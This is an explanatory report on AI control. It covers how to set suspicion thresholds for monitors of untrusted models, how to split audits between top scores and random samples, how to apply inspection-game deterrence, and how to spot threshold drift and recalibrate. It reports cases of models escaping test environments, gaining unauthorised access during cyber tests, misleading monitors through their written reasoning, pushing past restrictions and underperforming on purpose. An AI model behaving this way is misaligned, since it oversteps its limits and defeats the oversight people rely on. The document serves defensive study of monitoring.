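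Reviewing an environment differs from auditing a session. The flaws in the environments were mostly mistakes by the people who built them, not deliberate harm by a model. A reviewer can also test an environment repeatedly, whereas an auditor often has only the record of a finished session. But in both jobs, software raises a flag and a person with limited time decides whether it is justified. Dismissing the flag ends the matter, while upholding it creates more work.

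Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. If the invented company did the same and the extra checks added 15 minutes to each audit, detection would fall to 70% with a separation of 3, as in the earlier example of 45-minute audits. The company would still find more harm if recognition rose from 70% to above 75%. With a separation of 2, recognition would have to rise above 82%, because each lost audit would reduce detection more.

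Reviewers who recognise harm may also fail to respond well. Anthropic's staff decide how much effort to put into investigating strange behaviour they notice in a model, and they are less likely to pursue rare failures with no clear path to catastrophe. In February, Anthropic said it had not evaluated how well these investigations detect misaligned behaviour. It expected them to catch blatant cases but not necessarily subtle ones.

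Wrongly dismissed flags also distort a company's records. If the invented company's auditors recognise 70% of the 7.5 harmful sessions that reach them each week, they find about five and record the other two or so as false positives. Managers who trust these verdicts will underestimate the monitor's precision. If they then raise the threshold to reduce the auditors' workload, the auditors will see even fewer harmful sessions.

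## Dividing audits between the highest scores and random samples

So far, the hypothetical company has used all 1,000 of its weekly audits on the sessions with the highest suspicion scores. With a good monitor, this catches the most harm. But the company can't learn about harm in sessions below the threshold unless it also audits some of them at random.

### Why flagged sessions give a distorted picture

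Suppose the separation is 3 and the auditors recognise all the harm they see. They find an average of 7.5 harmful sessions a week among the 1,000 flagged ones. Managers would estimate a weekly total of 7.5 if they assumed that every unflagged session was harmless, or 750 if they assumed that harm was as common among unflagged sessions as among flagged ones. The true total in the example is 10, but the audit results are consistent with all three numbers.

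Auditing only the highest-scoring work creates selection bias. More audits of the same kind do not remove it, because they leave out the same part of the work every week. The bias can also affect the monitor if the company uses audit results to improve it. The examples of harm will all be of kinds that already score highly, so the monitor may get better at recognising only those kinds.

Random audits avoid the bias because the company knows each session's chance of selection. If it picks 200 of its 100,000 sessions at random, each has a 1 in 500 chance of being audited, so each harmful session found represents about 500 among all 100,000. This weighting, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off when the audits find few harmful sessions. If the 200 audits find one, the estimate is 500, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 to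 2,750.

### What random audits cost

If the company moves 200 of its 1,000 audits to random selection, 800 remain for the highest scores. The threshold then rises from 2.33 to 2.41 standard deviations above the harmless average, and detection falls from 75% to 72%. The table shows other divisions, calculated from the two-curve model.

| Random audits a week | Audits of the highest scores | Detection at separation 3 | At separation 2 | At separation 1 |
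|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 75% | 37% | 9% |
| 100 | 900 | 74% | 36% | 9% |
| 200 | 800 | 72% | 34% | 8% |
| 500 | 500 | 66% | 28% | 6% |

The loss is small because the company stops auditing only the 200 flagged sessions with the lowest scores, which are the least likely of the flagged sessions to be harmful. Even so, those 200 audits would have found a harmful session about every four weeks. The 200 random audits that replace them find one that the monitor missed about every three and a half years. Because the random audits find harm about 50 times less often, the company has to justify them by what it learns from them.

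### When random audits find nothing

Random audits will find no harm in most weeks, but they can still leave hundreds of harmful sessions undetected. Suppose auditors examine a random 300 of the 99,000 sessions that the original threshold leaves unflagged in a week, and find them all harmless. If 1% of the 99,000 were harmful, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about one time in 20. The company can therefore rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 1% would mean 990 harmful sessions.

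If *n* random audits find nothing, the highest rate of harmful sessions compatible with that result is about 3/*n*. With 200 audits a week, this limit is 1.5% after one week and 0.03% after a year. A rate of 0.03% would mean about 29 harmful sessions a week, ten times as many as the monitor misses in the example. To bring the limit down to the true number, the company would need over 100,000 random audits, which would take ten years.

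Random audits can't confirm that the monitor detects 75% of rare harm, but they can reveal that harm below the threshold has become common. If a new untrusted model did harm in 1% of its unflagged sessions, 200 random audits a week would have an 87% chance of including at least one harmful session in the first week and a 98% chance within two weeks. Audits of the highest scores might never reveal this, because they cover only the top of the ranking.

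### Why they matter more as the capability gap widens

Auditing the highest scores still finds more harm than auditing at random when the monitor is less capable. Even at a separation of 1, auditing the 1,000 highest-scoring sessions catches 9% of harmful sessions, compared with 1% for 1,000 sessions chosen at random.

But a wider capability gap gives the company more reason to doubt its detection rate. The company estimates that rate from planted tests, and a stronger model may do harm of a kind the company didn't think to test. Random audits don't depend on the monitor. Each session has the same chance of selection whatever its score, and the limit of 3/*n* holds however far apart the bell curves are and whatever their shape.

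The upper limit from random audits does depend on the auditors. If they recognise only 70% of the harm in randomly chosen sessions, 300 audits that find no harm rule out rates above 1.4% instead of 1%, so about 1,400 sessions could still be harmful. Auditors may well recognise a smaller share of the harm in random sessions than in flagged ones, because harm is far rarer among random sessions and the prevalence effect may be stronger. The company could put both kinds of session in one queue and hide the scores, so that auditors have no reason to read the random ones less carefully.

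### How tax agencies divide their audits

Tax agencies have faced the same choice for decades. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs two kinds of audit. Operational audits go to returns that a scoring formula marks as likely to understate tax. For research audits, the IRS draws about 15,000 returns a year at random within groups defined by income and tax credits, and examiners check them almost line by line.

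The IRS uses the random audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, and to build the scoring formula. It excludes the results of operational audits from both. The practice dates back to at least 1986, when Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a magazine article, described 50,000 random audits every two or three years, from which the IRS derived the scores for all other returns. The random audits therefore help to catch evaders by improving the scores.

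Henderson and colleagues tested whether one selection method could serve both purposes. They treated the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and used each method to select 600 of the more than 10,000 returns available each year. Because real audits take time, they supplied the results to each method only a year later.

Their mixed method first selects some of the highest-scoring returns. It then sorts the returns into bands by predicted risk, picks a band at random, with riskier bands more likely to be chosen, and draws a random return from that band. Returns with high scores are audited more often, but every return has a known chance of selection, so the researchers could weight the results as in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

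| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the population estimate | Spread of the error between runs (percentage points) | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8 | 36.5% |
| Mixed sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0 | 37.6% |
| Random only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7 | 53.1% |

Mixed sampling found about 5% less tax than auditing the highest predictions alone, and the confidence intervals overlapped, so the true difference may be even smaller. However, its 0.4% error is what remained after averaging 20 runs, and individual runs typically missed by about 31%. An agency with only one estimate would usually have come closer by auditing the highest predictions and using a statistical model to estimate the rest. But mixed sampling's errors cancel out over repeated samples, while the 16.4% error of the model-based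 method does not.

A simpler method chose about a tenth of its audits at random and the rest by predicted amount. It found $41.3 million and reduced the error of the model-based estimate from 16.4% to 6.1%. This split is close to what the invented company would get by moving 100 or 200 audits.

The company will probably learn less from its random audits than the IRS does. Nearly half of the random audits in the simulation found at least $200 of unpaid tax, while only one in 10,000 of the company's sessions is harmful. A few hundred audits are enough to estimate how common unpaid tax is, but a sample of that size will usually contain no harmful sessions. The IRS can also repeat its programme on a population that changes slowly. Australia's tax office pools random audits from several years because one year's sample is too small for the precision it wants. The company can pool audits from several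 weeks in the same way, but it has to start again when it replaces the untrusted model.

Tax agencies also know that their random audits miss some evasion and errors. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the IRS adjusts its random-audit results for what examiners failed to find. The adjustment raises the estimate of tax that individuals under-report from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. If the adjustment is right, careful examiners found only about half of the under-reported tax. GAO criticises the IRS for not having studied why so much goes undetected.

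The adjustment relies on differences in skill and experience between examiners, so it needs many cases per examiner. HMRC, the British tax authority, tried it on its own random audits but gave up because it had too few cases per caseworker. The company would have even less data, since its dozen auditors might together find one harmful session in several years of random audits. It would have to use planted tests to measure how well its auditors recognize harmful sessions.

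### Audits as a deterrent

Audits may also discourage violations. Game theorists study this effect through inspection games, which grew out of arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of events, such as seismic signals under a nuclear test ban, and must decide when to use those inspections. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the later work and treats inspection as an extension of an ordinary statistical test, in which the other party may choose its behaviour in response to the inspector's plan.

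Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the basic condition for deterrence. Let *g* be what the inspected party gains from an undetected violation, *L* what it loses if the inspector detects one, and *c* the chance of detection. Compliance brings neither gain nor loss. The expected value of a violation is then:

(1 − *c*) × *g* − *c* × *L*

A violation does not pay if this is zero or less, which means:

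*c* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*)

Avenhaus applies the same reasoning to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. If the fine is 20 times the fare, inspectors must check one passenger in 20 to remove the advantage of travelling without a ticket. Munich's figures roughly satisfied this rule, but the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, not all of it as the model had predicted. Avenhaus suggests that the checks were not purely random and did not allow enough for differences between passengers.

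The table applies the condition to the invented company, on the assumption that auditors recognise 90% of the harm they see.

| Audits | Chance of detection | Smallest loss that deters, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 highest scores, separation 3 | 67% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 highest scores, separation 2 | 33% | 2 |
| 1,000 highest scores, separation 1 | 8% | 11 |
| 1,000 random | 0.9% | 110 |
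| 200 random | 0.18% | 555 |

Auditing the highest-scoring sessions deters harm far better than auditing at random, as long as the monitor works. But the 67% chance of detection is an average over all harmful sessions, and the chance is close to zero for any kind of harm the monitor can't recognize. Random audits give every session a minimum chance of detection, but it is so low that only a very large loss from being caught would deter harm.

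Economists have also argued against random audits. *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1985) compares them with a cutoff rule, under which the agency announces that it will audit everyone who reports an income below a certain level and nobody above it. It shows that the cutoff rule does at least as well as random audits and, with fixed taxes and fines, secures truthful reports at the lowest cost. The rule works because people who evade tax understate their income, so the agency can reliably look for evasion among low reports. It also assumes that the agency can audit everyone below the cutoff. But suspicion scores indicate harm less reliably than low reports indicate evasion, especially after a change of model, and the company does not have the budget to audit every session that might be harmful.

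Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1984), in *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors*, point out that when an agency can do only a limited number of audits, each evader's risk of being audited falls as others evade too. In their model, a budget that is too small generally leads to total noncompliance. The company's scored audits have the same weakness, since a surge in harmful sessions lowers each one's chance of reaching an auditor. Random audits avoid this problem because a session's chance of selection depends only on the number of random audits and the total number of sessions.

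Random audits need not be spread evenly either. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models an auditor who chooses the probability of auditing each target and the severity of punishment. For example, the auditor could be a hospital checking who has opened patients' records. In the best policy, every target that receives audits is as attractive to a violator as the one the violator would choose, and less attractive targets receive none.

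Suppose 10,000 of the company's sessions involve critical systems, where undetected harm would bring the model a gain of 10 units. In the other 90,000, the gain would be 1 unit. Detection would bring a loss of 1,000 units in both groups. By the formula, the chance of detection needed for deterrence is about 1% in the critical sessions and 0.1% in the rest. If auditors recognize 90% of the harmful sessions they review, the company needs 110 random audits a week in critical work and 100 elsewhere, compared with 1,100 if every session had to meet the higher standard. To estimate the total number of harmful sessions, the company would count each one found in the critical sample as about 91 sessions and each one found in the other sample as 900. Contrary to the best policy of Blocki and colleagues, the company should keep some random audits even in work that offers little gain, because the estimate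 cannot cover a group that has none.

### Whether deterrence works on an AI model

These calculations assume that the inspected party weighs gains against losses and knows the inspector's policy. Tax agencies and transport companies can rely on this to some extent, because a fine and an unpaid tax are both sums of money. A company has no comparable measure of what an AI model would gain from a harmful act or lose through detection, so it cannot establish that a penalty is 110 times the gain. The company could withdraw the model or retrain it, but whether either counts as a loss depends on what the model is trying to achieve, and a company that knew this would need audits much less.

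Not all people respond to penalties. Reinganum and Wilde, in *An Equilibrium Model of Tax Compliance with a Bayesian Auditor*, assume that some taxpayers comply voluntarily and only the rest act strategically. An untrusted model might behave well without any threat, or do harm whatever the penalty, and the deterrence condition is irrelevant in both cases. The same model might behave differently from one task to another. The inspection-game studies described here concern governments, employees, passengers and taxpayers, so they provide no evidence of how often an AI model would respond as the theory assumes.

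The model would also have to know about the audits. Blocki and colleagues assume that the auditor commits to a policy and that the other party learns it, either through observation or because the auditor publishes it. An untrusted model may not know how often people check its work, or may not believe what its instructions say about this. A company that wants deterrence could openly state the share of random audits without revealing which sessions it will select, since it draws them at random.

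Announcing an audit policy helps only if the company keeps to it. Avenhaus shows that when inspections can raise false alarms and the inspector has made no commitment, the two sides do not settle into lawful behaviour and regular checks. If everyone complies, inspections seem a waste of money, but if inspections stop, violations become worthwhile again. A credible announcement that inspections will continue breaks this cycle. Random audits that find nothing for years are an obvious target for savings, and Henderson and colleagues report that the IRS has been shrinking its random programme and faces pressure to cut it further.

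Blocki and colleagues assume that harsher punishment also harms the auditor, for example because a fearful workplace is less productive. Similarly, the company would lose a useful model by withdrawing it, and would gain nothing if the auditor had been wrong. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies for inspected parties that act strategically, but leaves unreliable or partial checks and more varied penalties to future work. Both matter to the company, whose auditors sometimes miss harmful actions and sometimes flag harmless ones. The company can choose its number of random audits based on the rate of hidden harm it wants to be able to rule out, without assuming anything about the model's motives.

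## Recognising that a threshold is out of date

Random audits can take years to show that a monitor has begun to miss rare harm, so the invented company needs quicker signs that its suspicion threshold no longer suits the untrusted model. It usually knows about a model change before launch. Ordinary scores shift within hours of launch, and planted tests can reveal a fall in detection within days or weeks. An incident may come to light only months later. The earliest signs are easy to monitor, but they provide little information about the detection rate.

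### A new model or a higher capability score

Before the company switches to a new model, it can look up how much stronger that model is. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167. If a company kept GPT-5 as its monitor and gave its work to Astra, the capability gap between the two models would be 17 points.

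Such a gap is a good reason to measure detection again, but there is no known gap at which a threshold stops working, because nobody has measured how much each point reduces separation. A gap of 17 points would lower detection from 75% to 72% if every ten points reduced separation by 0.05 standard deviations, and to 43% if they reduced it by 0.5.

A threshold can also go out of date while the index stays the same. If the company gives its existing model new tools, longer tasks or different instructions, both the harmless and harmful sessions might change.

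Capability tests also stop registering progress once models reach the top of the scale. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, this has happened to Anthropic's best tests of whether its models can automate research. Developers then have to rely more on judgement. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, criticised an earlier use of judgement in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five thought this was likely or already possible, but all five changed their answers when Anthropic followed up. METR was concerned that the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

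Some assessments state which models they cover. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's February assessment of risks from automated R&D covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. The company could attach a similar note to its threshold, listing the untrusted model, monitor, instructions and kinds of task used in the calibration. Any change to that list would then be a reason to check the threshold, regardless of the capability score.

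### A shift in ordinary scores

Once the new model is in service, the company can quickly check whether its ordinary sessions score differently from the old model's. At 100,000 sessions a week, the monitor scores 1,000 in less than two hours. With a standard deviation of 10, the average of 1,000 scores typically varies by only about 0.3 points by chance, so a rise in the average from 20 to 21 would be noticeable. That one-point rise would increase flags from 1,000 to about 1,300 a week.

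Longer sessions can raise the count even if the model's behaviour per message stays the same. In the earlier example, where one harmless message in 1,000 reaches the threshold, lengthening sessions from 50 messages to 500 would raise the share of harmless sessions flagged from 5% to 39%.

A rise in flags could also mean that more sessions are harmful, and a few audits can usually show whether they are. If harmful sessions caused flags to double from 1,000 to 2,000, about half of all flagged sessions would be harmful, and auditors who examined 20 at random would almost certainly find several harmful ones. If all 20 were harmless, it would be more likely that flags rose because harmless sessions now score higher.

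A steady flag count is much less informative, because a fall in separation from 3 to 1 removes only six or seven flags a week. A very low count may mean that the monitor isn't running. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological and chemical weapons misuse did not run on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people produced roughly 133 million exchanges there. The Next Web reports that the setting that turned off blocking also stopped flags from being recorded, so reviewers had no flags to check.

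Anthropic later searched the stored transcripts with another model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the search flagged 62 transcripts that were not part of deliberate testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. These filters look for misuse by people, not deliberate harm by a model, but a suspicion monitor could fail in the same way. The company should therefore count the sessions that the monitor scores as well as those it flags. Planted tests would also quickly reveal that a monitor had stopped working. A monitor that normally catches 75% of them will miss four in a row only 0.4% of the time, so if the company ran one test a week, four straight misses would give strong evidence of a fault within a month.

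### A fall in planted-test detection

The number of planted tests the company needs depends on the size of the fall in detection it wants to notice. Let *p*₀ be the old detection rate and *p*₁ the new one. The company wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The approximate number of planted tests is then:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

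The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the distances that leave 5% and 20% of a normal curve in one tail.

| Detection falls from 75% to | Planted tests needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 480 |
| 60% | about 57 |
| 37% | about 9 |

With nine tests, the company would treat four or fewer detections as a warning. Nine tests are enough to notice a collapse in the detection rate, but noticing a moderate decline takes far more.

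The calculation assumes that the company knows the old rate exactly. If the 75% came from 30 detections in 40 tests, the true rate could have been between about 59% and 87%. If the company compared two measured rates, it would need about 120 tests on each model to notice a fall to 60%, or about 20 on each to notice a fall to 37%.

The company needs fewer tests if it compares average scores instead of counting detections. If the spread of harmful scores stays the same and the company knows their old average, it needs about 35 tests instead of 57 to notice the smaller fall, and about 7 instead of 9 to notice the larger one.

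A weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm will produce two or three false alarms a year. The company can run a second batch of tests after each alarm before it changes anything.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic published what it called an early pilot evaluation of the monitor for its coding agent. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates and sample sizes.

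| Test material | Number of tests | Measured detection | True rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sessions with subtle attacks | 187 | 91% | at least 87% |
| Simple sessions supplied by the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% | at least 92% |
| Sessions supplied by other outside researchers | 46 | 98% | at least 90% |
| Real sessions edited by hand | 5 | 5 of 5 | at least 55% |

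A monitor that catches only 55% of such cases would still catch five out of five about one time in 20. The edited sessions are probably the most like everyday work, but there are too few of them to show much, and no one had revised them repeatedly to make them harder for a monitor to detect.

Anthropic lists these rates without a false-positive rate, so readers cannot tell from them how much the monitor would detect at a fixed audit budget. The evaluation also left out the second model, which removes false alarms before a person sees the results. If that model kept 80% of the harmful sessions the monitor flagged, a measured detection rate of 91% would mean that about 73% of harmful sessions reached a person.

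### Why old test cases can hide the decline

Some of Anthropic's test material came from much older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the simulated results of the agent's actions in the set of 187, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the 37 simple sessions. Anthropic released six other models between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the report's main subject. The monitor, Opus 4.5, was therefore much stronger than the model that produced the 37 sessions, but weaker than the model it had to oversee in everyday use.

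Suppose the invented company keeps its planted tests from the old model, which score 50 on average. After the company changes models, the same monitor reads the same records and again flags about 75% of them at the threshold of 43. If the new model's harmful sessions average only 40, the monitor detects 37% of them, but the old tests cannot show this lower rate. If the company also buys a better monitor, results on the old tests may improve even while detection on the new model is lower than before.

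Adding a few new cases to the old ones doesn't fully solve the problem. If half the tests come from each model, the combined detection rate is 56%, and the company needs about 36 tests instead of 9 to notice the fall. It should report results separately for each model that produced the tests. The old cases are still worth running, because a change in their scores shows that the monitor itself has changed.

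Anthropic reasoned that because Opus 4.6 differed only moderately from Opus 4.5, experience with the older model could partly inform expectations about the newer one. METR thought the changes in scale and training were too large for this to give strong assurance, and asked for experiments showing that similar changes had left a model's behaviour much the same. They disagreed about whether the model had harmful goals, not about suspicion scores, but a company that reuses old planted tests relies on similar reasoning. It can check that reasoning by comparing the suspicion scores of old and new harmful sessions.

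Fresh tests have limits too. In April 2026, Anthropic measured how often Mythos Preview could complete a hidden task without detection. On one test, the rate in sessions with long written reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8%, while another test showed no clear change. Anthropic thought the model could probably recognise these tasks as tests, and the company could not rule out that the model had done badly on purpose. The instructions for the hidden task were part of the test, which may have made secrecy harder than in real use. The measured rate could therefore be too low or too high.

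### A failure that the tests did not cover

A company can only plant the kinds of harm it has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures outside that range. OpenAI had given a limited internal group access to a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. When the model met a restriction, it often kept trying where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. It took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI noticed these actions because it was monitoring this limited use, and it paused access.

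Many existing safety controls checked one action at a time. In a long session, each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better in long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low severity. The replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour, and OpenAI gives no counts, so the result does not give a detection rate. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access.

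If the invented company made the same change, it would have to calibrate its threshold from scratch, because a score for a single action and a score for a whole session measure different things, even if both run from 0 to 100. No number of planted tests of single actions would have revealed the need for this change.

### How late an incident can come to light

OpenAI's case came to light during limited use, but evidence of harm can also sit unnoticed in stored records for months. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a different incident, in which its models had escaped a sealed test environment. Anthropic said in August that this disclosure had prompted it to search its own records. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and led it to three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

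That search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic widened the search to 481 million transcripts only after this discovery, and found no other case of similar or worse severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) comments that almost no other developer could carry out such a search, and that even Anthropic did not find the January incident until August.

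If the invented company's separation fell from 3 to 2 and nobody noticed for 30 weeks (about seven months), the monitor would miss about 189 harmful sessions instead of 75. The seven-month delay is only one example and may not be typical. The incidents happened in evaluations built by an outside partner, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

Incidents also provide realistic test cases. Anthropic ran the monitoring pipeline from its August Risk Report on the three incidents from the first search. It would have flagged two of them, but probably not the most serious one, because the model's written reasoning misled the monitor. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions in that incident with the reasoning included and about 50% without it. A separate classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code would have stopped 66% of the actions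 in the same incident, but only 7% in one of the two that the monitor would have flagged.

Two detections in three cases are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 14%, so these replays provide almost no information about the average rate. They are useful because they exposed a kind of failure that Anthropic's earlier tests had not included. Before the incidents, those tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

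An incident can also change a company's overall judgement without a new measurement. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledged that its arguments probably still supported the "very low" rating.

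### Rules that require a new assessment

Developers and regulators have written some of these signs into formal rules. Anthropic expects to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. A schedule guarantees regular reviews, but a company can introduce a new model the day after a review. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in a separate update in April instead of waiting for the August report.

Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to update a model's safety report when they have reason to believe that the report no longer justifies their conclusion that the risks are acceptable. A material change in capabilities or a serious incident can be such a reason. For their most capable models, they also agree to update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

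Other rules apply only after an incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and in September 2026 OpenAI asked the US Congress to require prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls. The Next Web points out that such duties begin only when a company knows about the incident. Anthropic learned of its January incident in August.

A company can also list the conditions under which an assessment remains valid. Anthropic's sabotage report, which METR reviewed, listed claims that had to remain true for the assessment to cover later models. METR wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because another developer might have weaker safeguards.

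| Rule | What leads to a new assessment | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | three to six months have passed | a change soon after a report |
| EU Code of Practice | six months have passed for the most capable models, or the developer has reason to doubt its conclusion | a fall in detection that nobody has measured |
| Incident reporting | the developer learns of an incident | incidents that nobody has found |
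| Listed conditions | a condition no longer holds | changes that the list leaves out |

None of these triggers is a measured detection rate, so the invented company needs its own triggers. It could check its threshold whenever the untrusted model, the monitor, the tools or the kind of work changes, and after any incident, at any company, of a kind its planted tests don't cover. It could also investigate any week with fewer than about 905 or more than about 1,095 flags. Chance alone would push the count outside that range about once in seven years. Each week, it could run nine fresh planted tests and treat four or fewer detections as a warning. If the detection rate fell to 37%, the company would get a warning within two weeks about 96% of the time.

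## Resetting the threshold and the budget for a stronger model

A company has to repeat the calibration when it replaces its untrusted model or notices one of these warnings. Until it does, it does not know what share of the new model's harmful sessions reaches an auditor, so the example company should start by giving the new model only a small part of the work.

### Recalibrating step by step

Suppose the new model handles 10,000 of the 100,000 weekly sessions and the old model handles the rest. The company has no threshold for the new model yet, but its auditors can read the new model's 500 highest-scoring sessions each week and use their other 500 audits on the old model. They would then read one in 20 of the new model's sessions, which is enough to catch 64% of the harmful ones if the separation for the new model is 2. Detection for the old model falls from 75% to 68%. The company should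 also give the new model tasks in which a missed harmful session would do little damage.

OpenAI widens access in stages too. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three: research in sealed environments, practical work by employees, and release to outside users. A model needs a safety review to move between stages. Before employees could use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also required an evaluation of its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developer intends. Similarly, OpenAI restored only limited access to its long-running model after a pause.

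At 10,000 sessions a week, the company has enough scores for a first threshold after one week. It should settle the monitor's version and instructions before collecting them, since any later change could shift the scores again. The sessions need the same mix of tasks, tools and lengths as the work the model will do, because a threshold fitted to short bug fixes may flag far too many long projects. Before launch, the company can run the new model on copies of past tasks, much as OpenAI did when it simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with Astra. Real systems may respond differently from simulated ones, so the company should check the threshold again on live work.

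The company can set the threshold by ranking the scores as before, but it cannot assume that harm is as rare as it was with the old model. If auditors find harmful sessions among the 500 they read, the company should remove those sessions from the sample before setting the threshold. It can then check on the next week's sessions whether the threshold flags about 1%. While both models are in service, each needs its own threshold, because a score of 43 may be rare for one and common for the other.

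The company then needs planted tests that match the new model's ability. The new model should produce most of them, in a sealed copy of the company's systems where its actions have no real effects. People who know the field should confirm that each test contains harm that would have worked, since clumsy failures are easier to spot and would inflate the detection rate. The model may also underperform on purpose, which Astra could do without detection when OpenAI pushed it to in evaluations. Skilled staff should therefore improve some of the tests by hand, and the company should report those results separately.

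Developers should tune the monitor on one set of tests and measure it on another. Otherwise it may do well only on cases they have already seen.

Suppose the company scores 100 fresh tests and 37 reach the threshold. The true detection rate is probably between 28% and 47%, and the separation between about 1.7 and 2.3. The company should put the tests that reach the threshold into the auditors' ordinary queue, to learn how much of the harm its auditors recognise as well. It can then compare the result with a required rate it wrote down before the tests began. If the result falls short, the company has to change the audit budget, the monitor or the work it gives the model.

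### Who signs off and what to record

A manager who wants to launch the new model should not be the only person who approves the calibration. The head of auditing should confirm that the staff hours are available, and the people who measured detection should confirm their figures. Someone senior outside the product team should then accept the remaining risk, stated as a number. That person would be accepting about six missed harmful sessions a week at full volume, if detection is 37% and one session in 10,000 is harmful. This number excludes any harmful sessions that auditors fail to recognise.

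At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether the protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company has also signed agreements with four independent evaluators, and METR will assess both alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. An outside assessor could help the invented company by building planted tests that its own staff have never seen.

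OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The invented company can keep a shorter record, as long as someone who took no part in the calibration could repeat the calculation from it:

- the versions of the untrusted model, the monitor and any filter, with the monitor's instructions
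- the kinds of task covered, and the number and dates of the ordinary sessions
- the threshold, the measured false-positive rate and its margin of error
- who built the planted tests, and what happened to each one at every stage
- the average time per audit and the share of harm that auditors recognise
- the required detection rate, the people who approved the result, and the changes that end their approval

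The last item matters because approvals tend to stay in force after the conditions they were based on have changed. Anthropic dealt with a similar problem when it overhauled its training environments in spring 2026, by requiring staff to recertify every repaired environment before using it in another training run.

### Four remedies from the same starting point

Suppose the calibration gives a separation of 2. The company's 1,000 audits then cover 37% of harmful sessions, and the company wants to return to 75%. The table compares four remedies under the two-curve model, assuming each audit takes 30 minutes.

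| Remedy | Detection | Cost | Assumption | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More audits | 75% with about 9,200 a week | about 4,100 extra hours a week | new auditors recognise harm as often as present ones | auditors recognise fewer planted tests |
| Better monitor (separation 2.5) | 57% with 1,000 audits, 75% with about 3,390 | a more expensive model reads every session | the monitor is trustworthy, and the gain holds for the new model's harm | detection rises on old planted tests but not on fresh ones |
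| Second filter | 57% with 1,000 audits | another model reads about 5,000 sessions a week | the filter clears 80% of harmless flags and 10% of harmful ones | auditors find harm in a random sample of cleared sessions |
| Less work (20,000 sessions a week) | 64% with 1,000 audits | the model no longer does 80,000 sessions a week | the remaining work is no harder to monitor | sessions grow longer, or excluded tasks return under other names |

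More audits are the simplest remedy, but the company would need about 100 more full-time auditors who understand the new model's work. A better monitor saves most of that staff time but uses more computing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates the overhead of OpenAI's expanded monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors, though this varies widely between kinds of work.

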